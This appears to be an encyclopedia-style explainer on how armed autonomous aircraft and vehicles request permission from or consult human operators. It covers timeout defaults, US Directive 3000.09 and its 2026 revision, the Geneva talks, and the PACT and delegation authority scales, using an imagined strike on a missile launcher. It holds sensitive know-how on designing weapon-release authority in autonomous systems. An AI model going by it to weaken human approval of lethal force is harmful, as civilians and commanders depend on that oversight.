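# Permission and consultation requests in military autonomous systems

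## What permission and consultation requests are

A permission request is a message in which an autonomous military system asks a person to approve an action, such as firing a weapon, before taking it. A consultation request asks for a person's view before the system makes a decision, such as whether to stop searching and start following what it has found. Both divide a mission between software, which can run several aircraft or vehicles at once, and the people responsible for what those machines do.

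Such requests come from supervised autonomous systems, which are aircraft, ground vehicles or vessels whose software chooses and carries out actions toward goals that people have set, while a person watches and can step in. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) argue in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* that such a machine must be able to finish its mission alone, because the radio link may break. It may still ask for help with any task without being prompted, and the person in charge may intervene at any stage, even if the machine has not asked.

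The operator is the person who supervises the system during the mission and receives its requests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons defines the word a little more broadly, as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). The approving authority for a request is the person entitled to grant it, who may be the operator or someone higher in command.

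Mercier and colleagues describe a mission as a set of objectives. Their example is a ground robot that must go to a zone, detect fires there and return to base. When these objectives are put in order, they divide the mission into phases, each with its own aim. Weapon release is the act that commits a weapon to a target, whether by dropping a bomb, launching a missile or, where the drone is itself the munition, starting the final dive. White (2001), in *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, considered how an operator and an uncrewed combat aircraft might share decisions, particularly the authorisation of weapon release. In White's view, how they share decisions depends on political constraints as well as the aircraft's capability. An aircraft may therefore have to ask permission for a task it is able to do.

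### What a yes, a no and silence do

The surest way to tell kinds of message apart is to look at what happens after each possible answer, including no answer.

| | The person says yes | The person says no | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | The system may act, within the terms of the yes | The system may not act | The system may not act; it keeps waiting or drops the proposal |
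| Consultation request | The system settles the decision as it proposed | The system follows a rule that planners set beforehand, such as dropping the proposal or taking the person's choice instead | The system follows another such rule: proceed, drop the proposal or keep waiting |
| Notification | The system needs no answer and carries on | The operator must give an order to change anything | The system carries on |
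| Free action | The system sends no request | The operator must notice the action and give an order | The system carries on |

A system's timeout default is what it does when a request goes unanswered. A consultation request can have any of the three defaults in the table, but a permission request can never have "proceed", because it requires a yes. If software releases a weapon because sixty seconds passed without a reply, the operator received a consultation request, whatever the screen called it.

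A consultation request can look just like a permission request to an onlooker. This happens if planners decide that the system won't go ahead when the operator objects or when nobody answers. But the planners could change the rule so that silence lets the system go ahead, and the message would still be a consultation request. The two also differ in who can answer them, since whoever is supervising can give a view when consulted, but a permission counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it.

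Free action covers everything that needs neither an answer nor a message, such as adjusting height or choosing which camera to use. Much of what an autonomous system does has to be free action, because every request takes some of the operator's attention and needs a working link. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues strongly for this approach. It finds it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them so that a person keeps direct control, and adds that an adversary can interfere with the links such control depends on. It prefers that a commander state an intent and some limits and let the machine act inside them, much as with a subordinate unit. That is a good argument for fewer requests, but someone still has to decide which acts lie outside the limits and what the machine does when it reaches one.

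### Who uses these words

*Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) is one of the few works that use permission and consultation as a pair. The work was done at SRI International, a Californian research institute, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its test case was disaster relief, with software running simulated trucks and helicopters that gather information after a hurricane in Central America. Under a permission requirement, the software must get the supervisor's approval before it carries out certain actions, such as abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement names a class of decisions that the software must pass to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base. The software may act alone on anything the requirements don't cover.

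Each requirement can also be limited to a context. For example, the software might consult about staging bases only while it is in radio contact. When an event calls for a response, the software ranks the suitable plans and checks whether the first one needs permission. If it does, the software asks the supervisor. If the supervisor refuses, the software moves to the next plan and checks again, until it finds one it may carry out or has none left. A refusal therefore blocks one plan, but the software still pursues the goal. This is fairly harmless when the refused plan is to abandon a road survey, but much more delicate when it is to attack something.

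The scheme is a useful precursor, but it is incomplete. The prototype enforced permission requirements but not consultation requirements. A supervisor who is consulted makes the decision rather than just giving a view. Myers and Morley describe what happens when the supervisor denies a request, but not when the supervisor doesn't respond. They also blur the two terms, translating an instruction to "consult" about staging bases into what they call a permission requirement. Mercier and colleagues discuss an approach of the same type, in which the operator writes permissions and restrictions in advance, including rules about when to consult. They object that the operator must write many rules, that the rules may conflict, and that the machine cannot adapt its own autonomy.

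Other writers use different terms. White uses "authorisation", "consent" is also common, and some authors use "negotiation" when person and machine may exchange several proposals before either acts. Myers and Morley use "approval" for the supervisor's yes, but in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) it usually means the clearance that senior officials give a weapon before its development and again before its fielding, long before any mission. None of these terms indicates what the system does if no one answers, so a reader who finds one in a specification has to look for the timeout default.

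### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate about autonomous weapons mostly uses two phrases, "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person is in the loop when the system waits for their approval, and on the loop when the system goes ahead unless they stop it. *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (2024), a study of flight clearances for civil drones, describes the second similarly, as software making decisions by itself while a human operator monitors it and can intervene. A permission request puts a person in the loop. A notification leaves them on the loop, as does a consultation request when the system proceeds if it gets no reply. In both of those cases, the person's control depends on noticing in time to intervene.

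The Pentagon's categories do not exactly match "in the loop" and "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Operators can override these supervised weapons, but the weapons "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation", in the wording quoted by DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The first match is loose because a missile that homes in on a target an operator selected before launch is semi-autonomous, even though it never sends anyone a request. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American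 policy does not require a person in the loop, although officials and commentators keep citing such a rule.

Part of the trouble is that people apply the phrases to whole machines, when they fit single tasks much better. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", since the drone can fly the entire mission by itself while someone supervises. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. Just Security takes this as a case of a military holding a machine below its full capability. Both descriptions can also be true, with the operator on the loop while the drone finds and follows a target and in the loop when it is time to strike. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles before it attacks, reversed this division, with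 a person piloting it for most of the flight and giving up control only at the final dive.

The division can also change during a mission. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), which deals with drones that search for victims, lists a drone's ability to track "without permission" among the settings an operator may want to change. Turning that setting on lets the drone track without asking first and leaves its other tasks unchanged. Such a setting, which fixes how far the system may go on one task without a person, is an authority level. The British scheme PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) has six authority levels. The American directive likewise provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance because it shows which actions are theirs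 and which the system will perform.

### Four aircraft and a missile launcher

An imagined mission illustrates the definitions. One operator at a ground station supervises four armed, uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft have to find a mobile missile launcher in enemy territory, follow it and perhaps strike it. The launcher is a large truck that can hide, fire and drive off. The mission has five phases: transit, search, tracking, attack and return.

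The British defence research company QinetiQ has flown something close to this. In its trial, a Royal Air Force test pilot in a modified Tornado jet took charge of three simulated uncrewed aircraft and a real One-Eleven airliner standing in for a combat drone. Innovations Report's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple unmanned aircraft* describes how the four aircraft organised themselves, sensed their surroundings and aimed simulated weapons at a moving target, while the pilot kept the final decision to fire. FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial* reports that the pilot also prioritised the targets before authorising the attack, and found the job "no more difficult a demand" than working a sensor such as a targeting pod. That is encouraging, but it is one test pilot's opinion, the targets and weapons were simulated, and a crew aboard the airliner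 handled safety, take-off and landing.

During transit in the imagined mission, the aircraft keep their distance from one another and fly around a storm without consulting anyone. They might need permission if the only way around the storm is over a border their orders forbid them to cross. When they reach the search area, they might only notify the operator that the search has begun.

During the search, the four aircraft split the area. One camera picks up a long vehicle under netting, and the software rates it as probably the launcher. Following it would take two aircraft off the search and leave half the area unwatched. A consultation request makes sense here because the operator may have information the aircraft lack, such as a report that another unit saw the launcher thirty kilometres away an hour ago. If no answer comes, the system could reasonably start tracking anyway, since it can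 go back to searching.

Tracking is again mostly free action, as the aircraft hand off the vehicle from one camera to the next. At the end of the phase, the system proposes to move on to the attack. This move puts aircraft into position but does not release a weapon, so an operator who approves it has not approved weapon release. If one approval is allowed to cover both, a permission request disappears without anyone deciding to remove it.

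In the attack phase, the system asks permission to release a weapon, stating the target, the weapon and the aircraft that would use it. The approving authority may be at a headquarters rather than at the operator's desk, so the request may have to be relayed, and in that time the launcher may start its engine or a bus may pull up beside it. If the first weapon misses, a second release needs separate approval unless the first approval clearly covered it.

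On the return leg, an aircraft low on fuel can turn for home and notify the operator, but it might consult first if leaving means losing sight of a launcher that survived. An aircraft with a failing engine may have to drop an unused bomb before it can land. Dropping it does not commit the weapon to a target, so it is not weapon release as defined above, but a commander could well want the aircraft to request permission because the bomb will still hit something.

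## Finding out what law and policy require

Treaties, national policy and commanders' orders already require human approval for some steps, so a designer is not free to decide every step that needs it. Commanders' orders are a good place to start because they are the most specific, and armed forces developed their form for people long before they had machines to apply them to.

### How armed forces control people who shoot

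Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They are often stricter than the law of war, since a commander may forbid a lawful attack that would widen the conflict or alienate an ally. Each operation has its own rules, which are often secret and may change from week to week, so software with one permanent set of rules would soon be out of date.

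Air defence units also work under a weapons control status, a setting that a commander can change with a word over the radio.

| Status | What a human crew may fire at | What the same status would mean for an autonomous launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | It needs a person's yes for each engagement |
| Tight | Only targets that the crew has positively identified as hostile | It may fire without a request, if the commander trusts the software to identify targets |
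| Free | Any target that the crew has not positively identified as friendly | It may fire without a request at anything it does not recognise as friendly |

Only the "hold" status works like a permission requirement. Under "tight" and "free", a crew may fire without asking anyone, so a military that gives a machine the same status as its human crews has not required a person to approve each shot. The statuses also rely on the crew's judgment. Under "free", a crew may hold its fire because an unidentified aircraft is climbing slowly along an airline route, but software will do so only if someone programmed it to.

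Self-defence rules are also hard to apply to uncrewed aircraft. A crew under "hold" may shoot to save their own lives. An uncrewed aircraft has no crew on board, so its commander has to decide whether it may fire only to protect the aircraft.

Rules of engagement also specify who may approve a strike. A commander can delegate approval of ordinary strikes to a junior officer but keep the authority to approve others, such as a strike beside a hospital or one likely to kill more than a set number of civilians. In the imagined mission from the previous section, the operator might be allowed to approve a strike on the missile launcher while it stands in open desert. Once it parks next to a school, a general might have to approve the strike. The designer therefore needs to know whether a strike needs permission, who can give it, and which changes on the ground would shift the decision to someone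 else.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known national policy, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who or what selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and choose when to fire.

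An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it. It counts as operator-supervised if the operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A weapon can choose when to fire and still be semi-autonomous. An operator could select the launcher at ten o'clock and the aircraft could release its weapon at a quarter past, with no further message between them. So even the category with the most human control does not require a permission request at weapon release. It requires a person to select the target, which they can do by answering a request or by entering coordinates before take-off. If the operator told the aircraft to strike any launcher of a certain model, the aircraft would be acting as an autonomous weapon, because under the directive a type of vehicle is not a specific target group.

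Whatever the category, the design must allow the people in charge to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase appeared in the first version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and still has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch regards human judgment as essential to obeying the law of war and criticises the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the phrase in 2023. The criticism is fair from a designer's point of view, because designers cannot tell from the phrase whether a system must request permission. A commander might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by choosing the weapon, the area and the time and then letting the weapon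 run.

The directive comes closer to requiring permission requests in its rule about limits. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Suppose that orders confine an attack to one valley, and the target, a launcher, drives out of the valley while an aircraft is lining up to attack it. The aircraft must either break off or ask the operator and wait. If it asks, it is making a permission request, because it may not continue if nobody replies.

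This rule leaves much to the designer, who could satisfy it with a weapon that always breaks off the engagement and never asks the operator for input. It also refers only to the operator's input. Where the rules of engagement reserve the decision to strike for someone more senior, the operator's approval would satisfy the directive but would not authorize the strike.

### Does every strike need approval?

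The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. Horowitz has pointed this out, and the text supports him. The directive requires senior officials to approve a weapon and its intended uses before development and again before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. These officials do not review individual attacks. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, as saying that the directive does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

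Some autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt. Both kinds may target only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. A provision in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and bills, would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

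The belief has some basis in practice. Just Security interprets the policy to mean that the American military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use. It knows of no reports to the contrary, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed this.

The directive can also make a permission request compulsory for a particular weapon. Commanders must use each weapon in a way consistent with its design and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If officials approved an aircraft as semi-autonomous, and its operator selects targets by answering requests, a commander can't simply switch the requests off. The directive constrains designers too, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act as an autonomous one. Adding an authority level that lets the aircraft choose and strike targets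 without asking permission would therefore require senior review, even if every unit left that setting off.

### The 2026 revision and the dispute over definitions

The directive's 2023 text may have been replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. (According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, "Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer version.

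The memorandum gives little reason to expect a stricter rule on approvals. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a person on the loop. It also directs officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But the new directive must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", which should protect approvals that rules of engagement reserve to senior commanders.

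Gallego (2026), a United States senator, wrote to the Secretary a week later to object to a rapid rewrite. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. A less familiar worry in the letter is that an adversary might deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, to get the host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego made these predictions before the new text existed, but they identify what a designer should compare when a new version appears, including any change to testing or to the operator's role in using force.

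A supplier's contract may also require approvals, though such terms are unreliable in the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered vendors in January 2026 to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms prohibiting the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum goes further and directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

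Specialists disagree about how much of the directive needs changing. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no need for a broad rewrite but criticized the lack of definitions for newer Pentagon terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems". Just Security takes a similar view of the 2026 update and focuses on the term "specific target group". In its example, a swarm of drones is sent to strike a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one or whether the operator's selection lapsed when the formation broke up.

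CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a larger change, which is to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for permission requests because software at a headquarters may have picked and ranked the targets long before an aircraft asks to release a weapon. The operator would then be approving the last step in a series of machine decisions, but under a definition that covers only the aircraft, the operator would count as having selected the target. The scattered tanks are an easier problem for designers, who can have the drones ask again whenever the group breaks up, whatever the Pentagon decides.

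### The Red Cross, the states and the Geneva talks

No treaty requires a person to approve each use of force beforehand. States have discussed the matter for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A weapon that waits for a person to approve each strike falls outside that definition. A ban on some class of autonomous weapons would therefore require human approval for that class, even if the treaty never mentioned requests.

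The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area and duration, as well as human supervision and the ability to intervene. In effect, a person would have to decide on each attack on people, but could supervise some attacks on equipment without approving each one.

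JURIST reports that states divided at the convention's review conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the campaign for a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. According to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), France maintains that a human must remain in the decision-making loop. That position is closer to requiring human approval than the American wording about appropriate judgment is.

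Counts of the treaty's supporters should be read with care. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, puts the number of states pressing for new law at over 100. A state can want a treaty without wanting a person to approve every strike.

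The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not get its way, and the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the states gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and the law professor Ziegler (2026) gave an account of the talks the lukewarm title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A designer can expect no binding answer from this process before the end of 2028, and any party that opposes a requirement to obtain permission can keep it out of the text.

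### The case for a compulsory yes and the case against

Supporters of requiring human approval before a weapon is released can cite the existing law of war. People who plan or decide on an attack must do what they feasibly can to check that the target is a military one. They must also weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong about either. A bus may pull up beside the target at the last minute, and a person who has to approve the release at least has a chance to notice. Opponents answer that the law does not set a time for these judgments, so a commander could make them in advance for a weapon that can reach only an empty stretch of sea. That approach does not work for a target on a busy road, where nobody can know hours ahead what will be next to it.

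Accountability is another reason to require human approval. If a drone unlawfully strikes one of the scattered tanks, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible. Requiring approval for each strike would identify who made each decision. The American reply is that the responsible people are already identified, since the directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The White House memorandum likewise holds commanders at every level accountable for the lawful use of AI. But these duties do not settle who is to blame for a choice that no person made. Requiring approval, however, can make the operator a scapegoat if requests come so fast that errors are hard to avoid.

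The best argument against a universal rule is that approval can take too long. A ship under attack from twenty missiles may have only seconds to respond, and it could be sunk if its defences had to wait for twenty approvals. Supporters of the rule can accept an exception for such cases. The American exemption for these defences applies only when an operator can step in and the targets are equipment. It does not cover a drone that has been following a truck for an hour and has had time to request approval.

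Opponents also point out that an enemy who jams the radio link could disable any weapon that has to request permission. Some drones have reportedly already attacked without a working link, which suggests that armies feel this pressure. But a weapon that breaks off its attack when it gets no answer has failed safely, and there may be another chance to hit a target such as a missile launcher the next day. The consequences of breaking off depend on the target. They are serious if the launcher is about to fire on a city, so a commander then has good reason to arrange approval before the link fails.

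A further objection is that weapons have long worked without human approval for each use. In Al-Monitor, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, which is autonomous in that it explodes when someone steps on it. But most states have banned such mines by treaty, which weakens the example as an argument against a rule. Jean-Marc Rickli, a security analyst in Geneva, adds in the same article that AI drones can adapt to their surroundings and pick targets that nobody chose beforehand, which no mine can do.

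These arguments make a good case for requiring human approval when the target is a person, or when software has found the target during the mission in a place where civilians may be, but a poor case for requiring it when a ship is shooting down missiles. Designers can apply this distinction without waiting for a treaty.

### Few rules on mission phases

Almost all of these rules concern the use of force, and few affect the move from one mission phase to the next. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a scout drone that searches an area, follows a vehicle and flies home. For armed aircraft, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets the software acquire, track and identify possible targets. The four aircraft could move from search to tracking, and then into position for an attack, without consulting anyone, as long as a person selects the target.

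Consultation is therefore largely up to the designer. The Department of Defense requires an interface that gives operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. An operator with such an interface could see that the aircraft are about to stop searching and prevent it. But the directive does not require the system to consult the operator before a phase change, and it has no rule for what should happen if the operator objects or doesn't reply.

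A commander's orders can still require permission for a phase change. In the imagined mission, the rules of engagement may allow only a headquarters to approve crossing the forbidden border, even when nobody is about to fire. Commanders may also restrict the use of a targeting radar, because a pilot who detects one may take it for the start of an attack. A designer who searches the orders only for the word "weapon" would miss both restrictions.

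## Sorting actions and decisions by who must agree

Law and orders determine in advance who must agree to a few steps of a mission, mostly the ones that involve weapons. For each remaining step, the designer has to decide whether the system needs permission, should consult, should send a notification or can simply act.

Permission and consultation, as a pair of classes, came to combat aircraft from office software. Baxter and Horn (2005), in *Controlling teams of uninhabited air vehicles*, took them from *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* by Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003). Myers, of the disaster-relief scheme, was one of those colleagues. Adjustable autonomy means choosing, for each decision, whether the software, its user or another program should make it. Maheswaran and colleagues describe a user-based form, in which, roughly, the user writes the rules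 about when the software must ask, and an agent-based form, in which the software decides for itself whether to ask. Either may suit a program that books meetings, but an armed aircraft that decided for itself whether it needed permission could conclude that it didn't, so people have to sort its actions and decisions before it takes off.

### Goals, means and single acts

A scheme that QinetiQ published in 2010 sorts goals by where they come from. The user specifies some goals, such as finding a launcher. The system proposes others during the mission, such as following a vehicle it has just spotted, and a person may have to authorise those. The system handles internal goals, such as keeping aircraft apart, without authorisation.

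This is a good first pass because it points the designer to the goals that arise in flight, which nobody has considered yet. But "may have to authorise" covers both permission and consultation, so the designer still has to choose between them for each proposed goal. A user-specified goal can also include the most serious act of the mission. If the operator ordered the aircraft to destroy the launcher, releasing a weapon at it serves a goal that a person has already approved, so a designer who sorted only by goals might conclude that the aircraft need not ask again.

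The COMPACT project distinguishes a change of goal, a change of means and a single act, sends each to a different authority, and records the arrangement in formal agreements. In the imagined mission, giving up the launcher to attack a radar station would be a change of goal, and the obvious person to ask is the commander who set the goal. Sending two aircraft after the launcher instead of the planned one would be a change of means, which the operator can handle. Dropping one bomb would be a single act, and that decision goes to whoever has the authority to approve the strike.

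Sorting decisions this way keeps an operator's authority to swap one aircraft for another from becoming authority to swap one target for another. Some decisions fit two categories. Choosing a heavier bomb changes the means of attack, but if the launcher is near houses, it may also determine how many people die, and a senior officer may have reserved that decision. In such cases, it is safer to send the decision to the more senior of the two authorities and accept the delay.

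### The six levels of PACT

Unlike those two schemes, PACT, the British scheme of authority levels, fixes how much freedom the machine gets on a given task. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 NATO symposium paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes how PACT grew out of a Ministry of Defence project on computer help for fast-jet pilots. Researchers had earlier proposed a "safety net" that would take control from a pilot who had blacked out or could no longer tell which way was up. Pilots were wary, and the idea of overriding them "proved hard to sell". With PACT, the pilot decides before the flight how much authority the computer has on each task.

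| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot keeps | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Automatic | Act by itself, with warnings if something fails | The power to interrupt | The computer acts |
| 4 | Direct support | Announce an action, then take it unless the pilot revokes it | The power to revoke the action | The computer acts |
| 3 | In support | Advise an action, then take it if the pilot authorises it | Accepting the advice and authorising the action | The computer does not act |
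| 2 | Advisory | Give advice | Accepting the advice and carrying it out | Nothing happens |
| 1 | At call | Give advice when the pilot requests it | Full authority | Nothing happens |
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Full authority | Nothing happens |

The names of levels 1 to 4 come from army terms for the support one unit gives another, and Taylor and colleagues hoped military users would grasp them easily. Level 5 is free action, or notification if the computer also reports what it is doing. Level 4 is a consultation request with "proceed" as its timeout default. Level 3 is a permission request, provided the pilot is entitled to say yes. At the three lowest levels the pilot does the work, so the computer has nothing to request.

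Taylor and colleagues call the pilot's settings a contract, a word borrowed from aircrews in air defence. For each task, the contract sets a default level, the other levels the task may move to and the circumstances that trigger a move. Pilots can set levels while planning the flight and change them in the air by voice, on a touch screen or with buttons on the throttle and stick. The computer can also change them under rules the pilot has agreed to.

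PACT's contract lets the pilot consider the terms in a briefing room instead of under fire, though it is only loosely a contract because the software cannot reject them. The pilot is the only human party and chooses the level, so PACT has no place for a general who must approve a strike near a school. An armed drone needs some levels that its operator cannot select. PACT's display already marks the levels that are unavailable for a task, and a commander could use the same feature to cap weapon release at level 3.

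The paper's worked example is chaff, the clouds of metallic strips that an aircraft releases to confuse radar. The default for releasing it is level 5, because a missile may be seconds away. When less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains, the contract allows the level to drop to 4, 2 or 0. Taylor and colleagues don't explain why levels 3 and 1 are excluded, which may just reflect one hypothetical pilot's preferences.

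The drop itself makes sense. A needless release does almost no harm when the dispenser is full, but when it is nearly empty, the same release may leave the pilot without protection on the way home. Because the same act can affect later choices differently, a designer has to sort each act together with the circumstances in which it happens. A list that classed every chaff release as automatic would be wrong for the last third of the supply.

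### Acting if authorised and acting unless revoked

Levels 3 and 4 can look much alike on a screen. In both, the computer proposes an action that the pilot can accept or reject. They differ in what happens if the pilot doesn't respond, as a timeline from Taylor and colleagues shows.

Their imaginary pilot is flying home from an attack on an airfield when a missile battery's radar detects the aircraft. The computer offers to jam the radar at level 3 and, at level 2, recommends a sharp turn for the pilot to fly. It is set to release chaff at level 5, but the level drops to 4 when the supply falls below 30 per cent. For the jamming, the timeline groups "reject" with "do nothing", and no jamming starts in either case. For the chaff at level 4, it groups "accept" with "do nothing", and the chaff is released in either case. The pilot gets the message "Option jam" for the jamming and "About to chaff"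 for the chaff. The exchange takes about six seconds.

At level 3 the system acts only if the pilot agrees, so it won't act if the pilot has fainted. At level 4 it acts unless the pilot stops it, so the pilot has a say only while they can notice the message, decide and reply in time. A pilot who answers every message promptly might never find out which level is in force, so anyone checking a design should test what happens when the pilot doesn't reply.

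This problem is worse when the operator is remote. PACT was built for a pilot in the aircraft, whose replies reach the system by wire. A drone operator replies by radio, so an enemy who jams the link prevents the operator from revoking an action, and level 4 becomes level 5 without anyone changing the setting. At level 3, the same jamming leaves the drone waiting for approval, so it may lose a target but does not strike unsupervised.

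Automatic changes of level need the same care. Later in the story, after two missiles have exploded nearby and fuel has begun to leak, sensor readings of the pilot's gaze and bodily signs suggest stress. Under the contract, the computer raises the level for flares and electronic countermeasures from 3 to 4. Because fuel is short, it also lowers the level for evasive manoeuvres from 3 to 2. The pilot can ask for the reason, which appears as "Reduced pilot capacity", and can override any change.

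This rule is sensible for flares, since an overloaded pilot may miss a question and a wasted flare rarely hurts anyone. It would be perverse for weapon release, because silence would start to count as consent just when the pilot is least able to object. No trigger in a contract should be able to move weapon release from level 3 to level 4.

The evidence that pilots can work with such levels is encouraging but limited. A Royal Air Force test pilot repeatedly flew the sequence successfully, and the research agency demonstrated a version of it to the ministry in March 2001. Because the pilot was an expert defending a single aircraft, these flights provide little evidence of how well a person at a ground station could work with the levels while supervising four.

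### Tasks inside tasks

Each step of a mission contains smaller steps, and a level of autonomy set for the larger step may also apply to the smaller ones. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explains this by comparing a machine to an employee who arranges the boss's travel. The employee has more autonomy if the boss says only "Get me to LAX on Monday" than if the boss also names the booking site and asks for a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. Autonomy also grows when the employee needs fewer approvals or may spend more money without asking.

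Miller's scale of authority has seven settings:

- *Full* is free action.
- *Inform* is close to notification, except that the supervisor has no power to override what the machine reports.
- *Override* lets the machine go ahead until the supervisor steps in, perhaps after an agreed pause. If the machine asks and then pauses, this is a consultation request that treats silence as consent. If it does neither, it is a notification with a stop button.
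- *Approval* is a permission request.
- *Recommend* lets the machine suggest a plan, while the person decides on it and chooses who carries it out.
- *Monitor* lets the machine comment on a plan that the person is making.
- *None* means that the person has delegated nothing.

Miller admits that with Override, the supervisor may not be able to step in quickly enough, and a sudden intervention may make the system unstable. Both problems are reasons to be suspicious of a designer who offers a way to stop the system instead of building one that asks first.

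In the paper's example, a drone sent to photograph a target might need Approval to take off and have Full authority over the flight, but only Recommend authority over the photograph. A supervisor can therefore delegate a mission while keeping control of particular parts. By default, however, each part may inherit the whole mission's setting. If a designer gives an attack phase Override authority and doesn't set weapon release separately, the aircraft may release a weapon unless somebody stops it, even though nobody chose that rule for weapon release.

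As a safeguard, Miller's paper assumes a standing rule of engagement that a human operator must always approve weapon release, so "any task which involves weapons release" can have at most Approval authority. American policy has no such rule covering every weapon, but a commander can impose one, and software can then apply the limit throughout the plan.

Permission can also depend on who owns the equipment. In another of Miller's examples, the software may use a company's own drone freely but must ask before using one that belongs to the battalion, the larger unit above the company. The four aircraft in the imagined mission could borrow a tanker to stay in the air longer. The tanker's commander would want to be asked first, but a designer who looked only for danger would make refuelling a free action, because it is harmless and easy to break off.

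### Five tests for each step

Five tests, which work best in this order, can determine who must agree to most actions and decisions: what the law requires, whether the action can be reversed, how it affects later choices, who has better information, and how much time is available.

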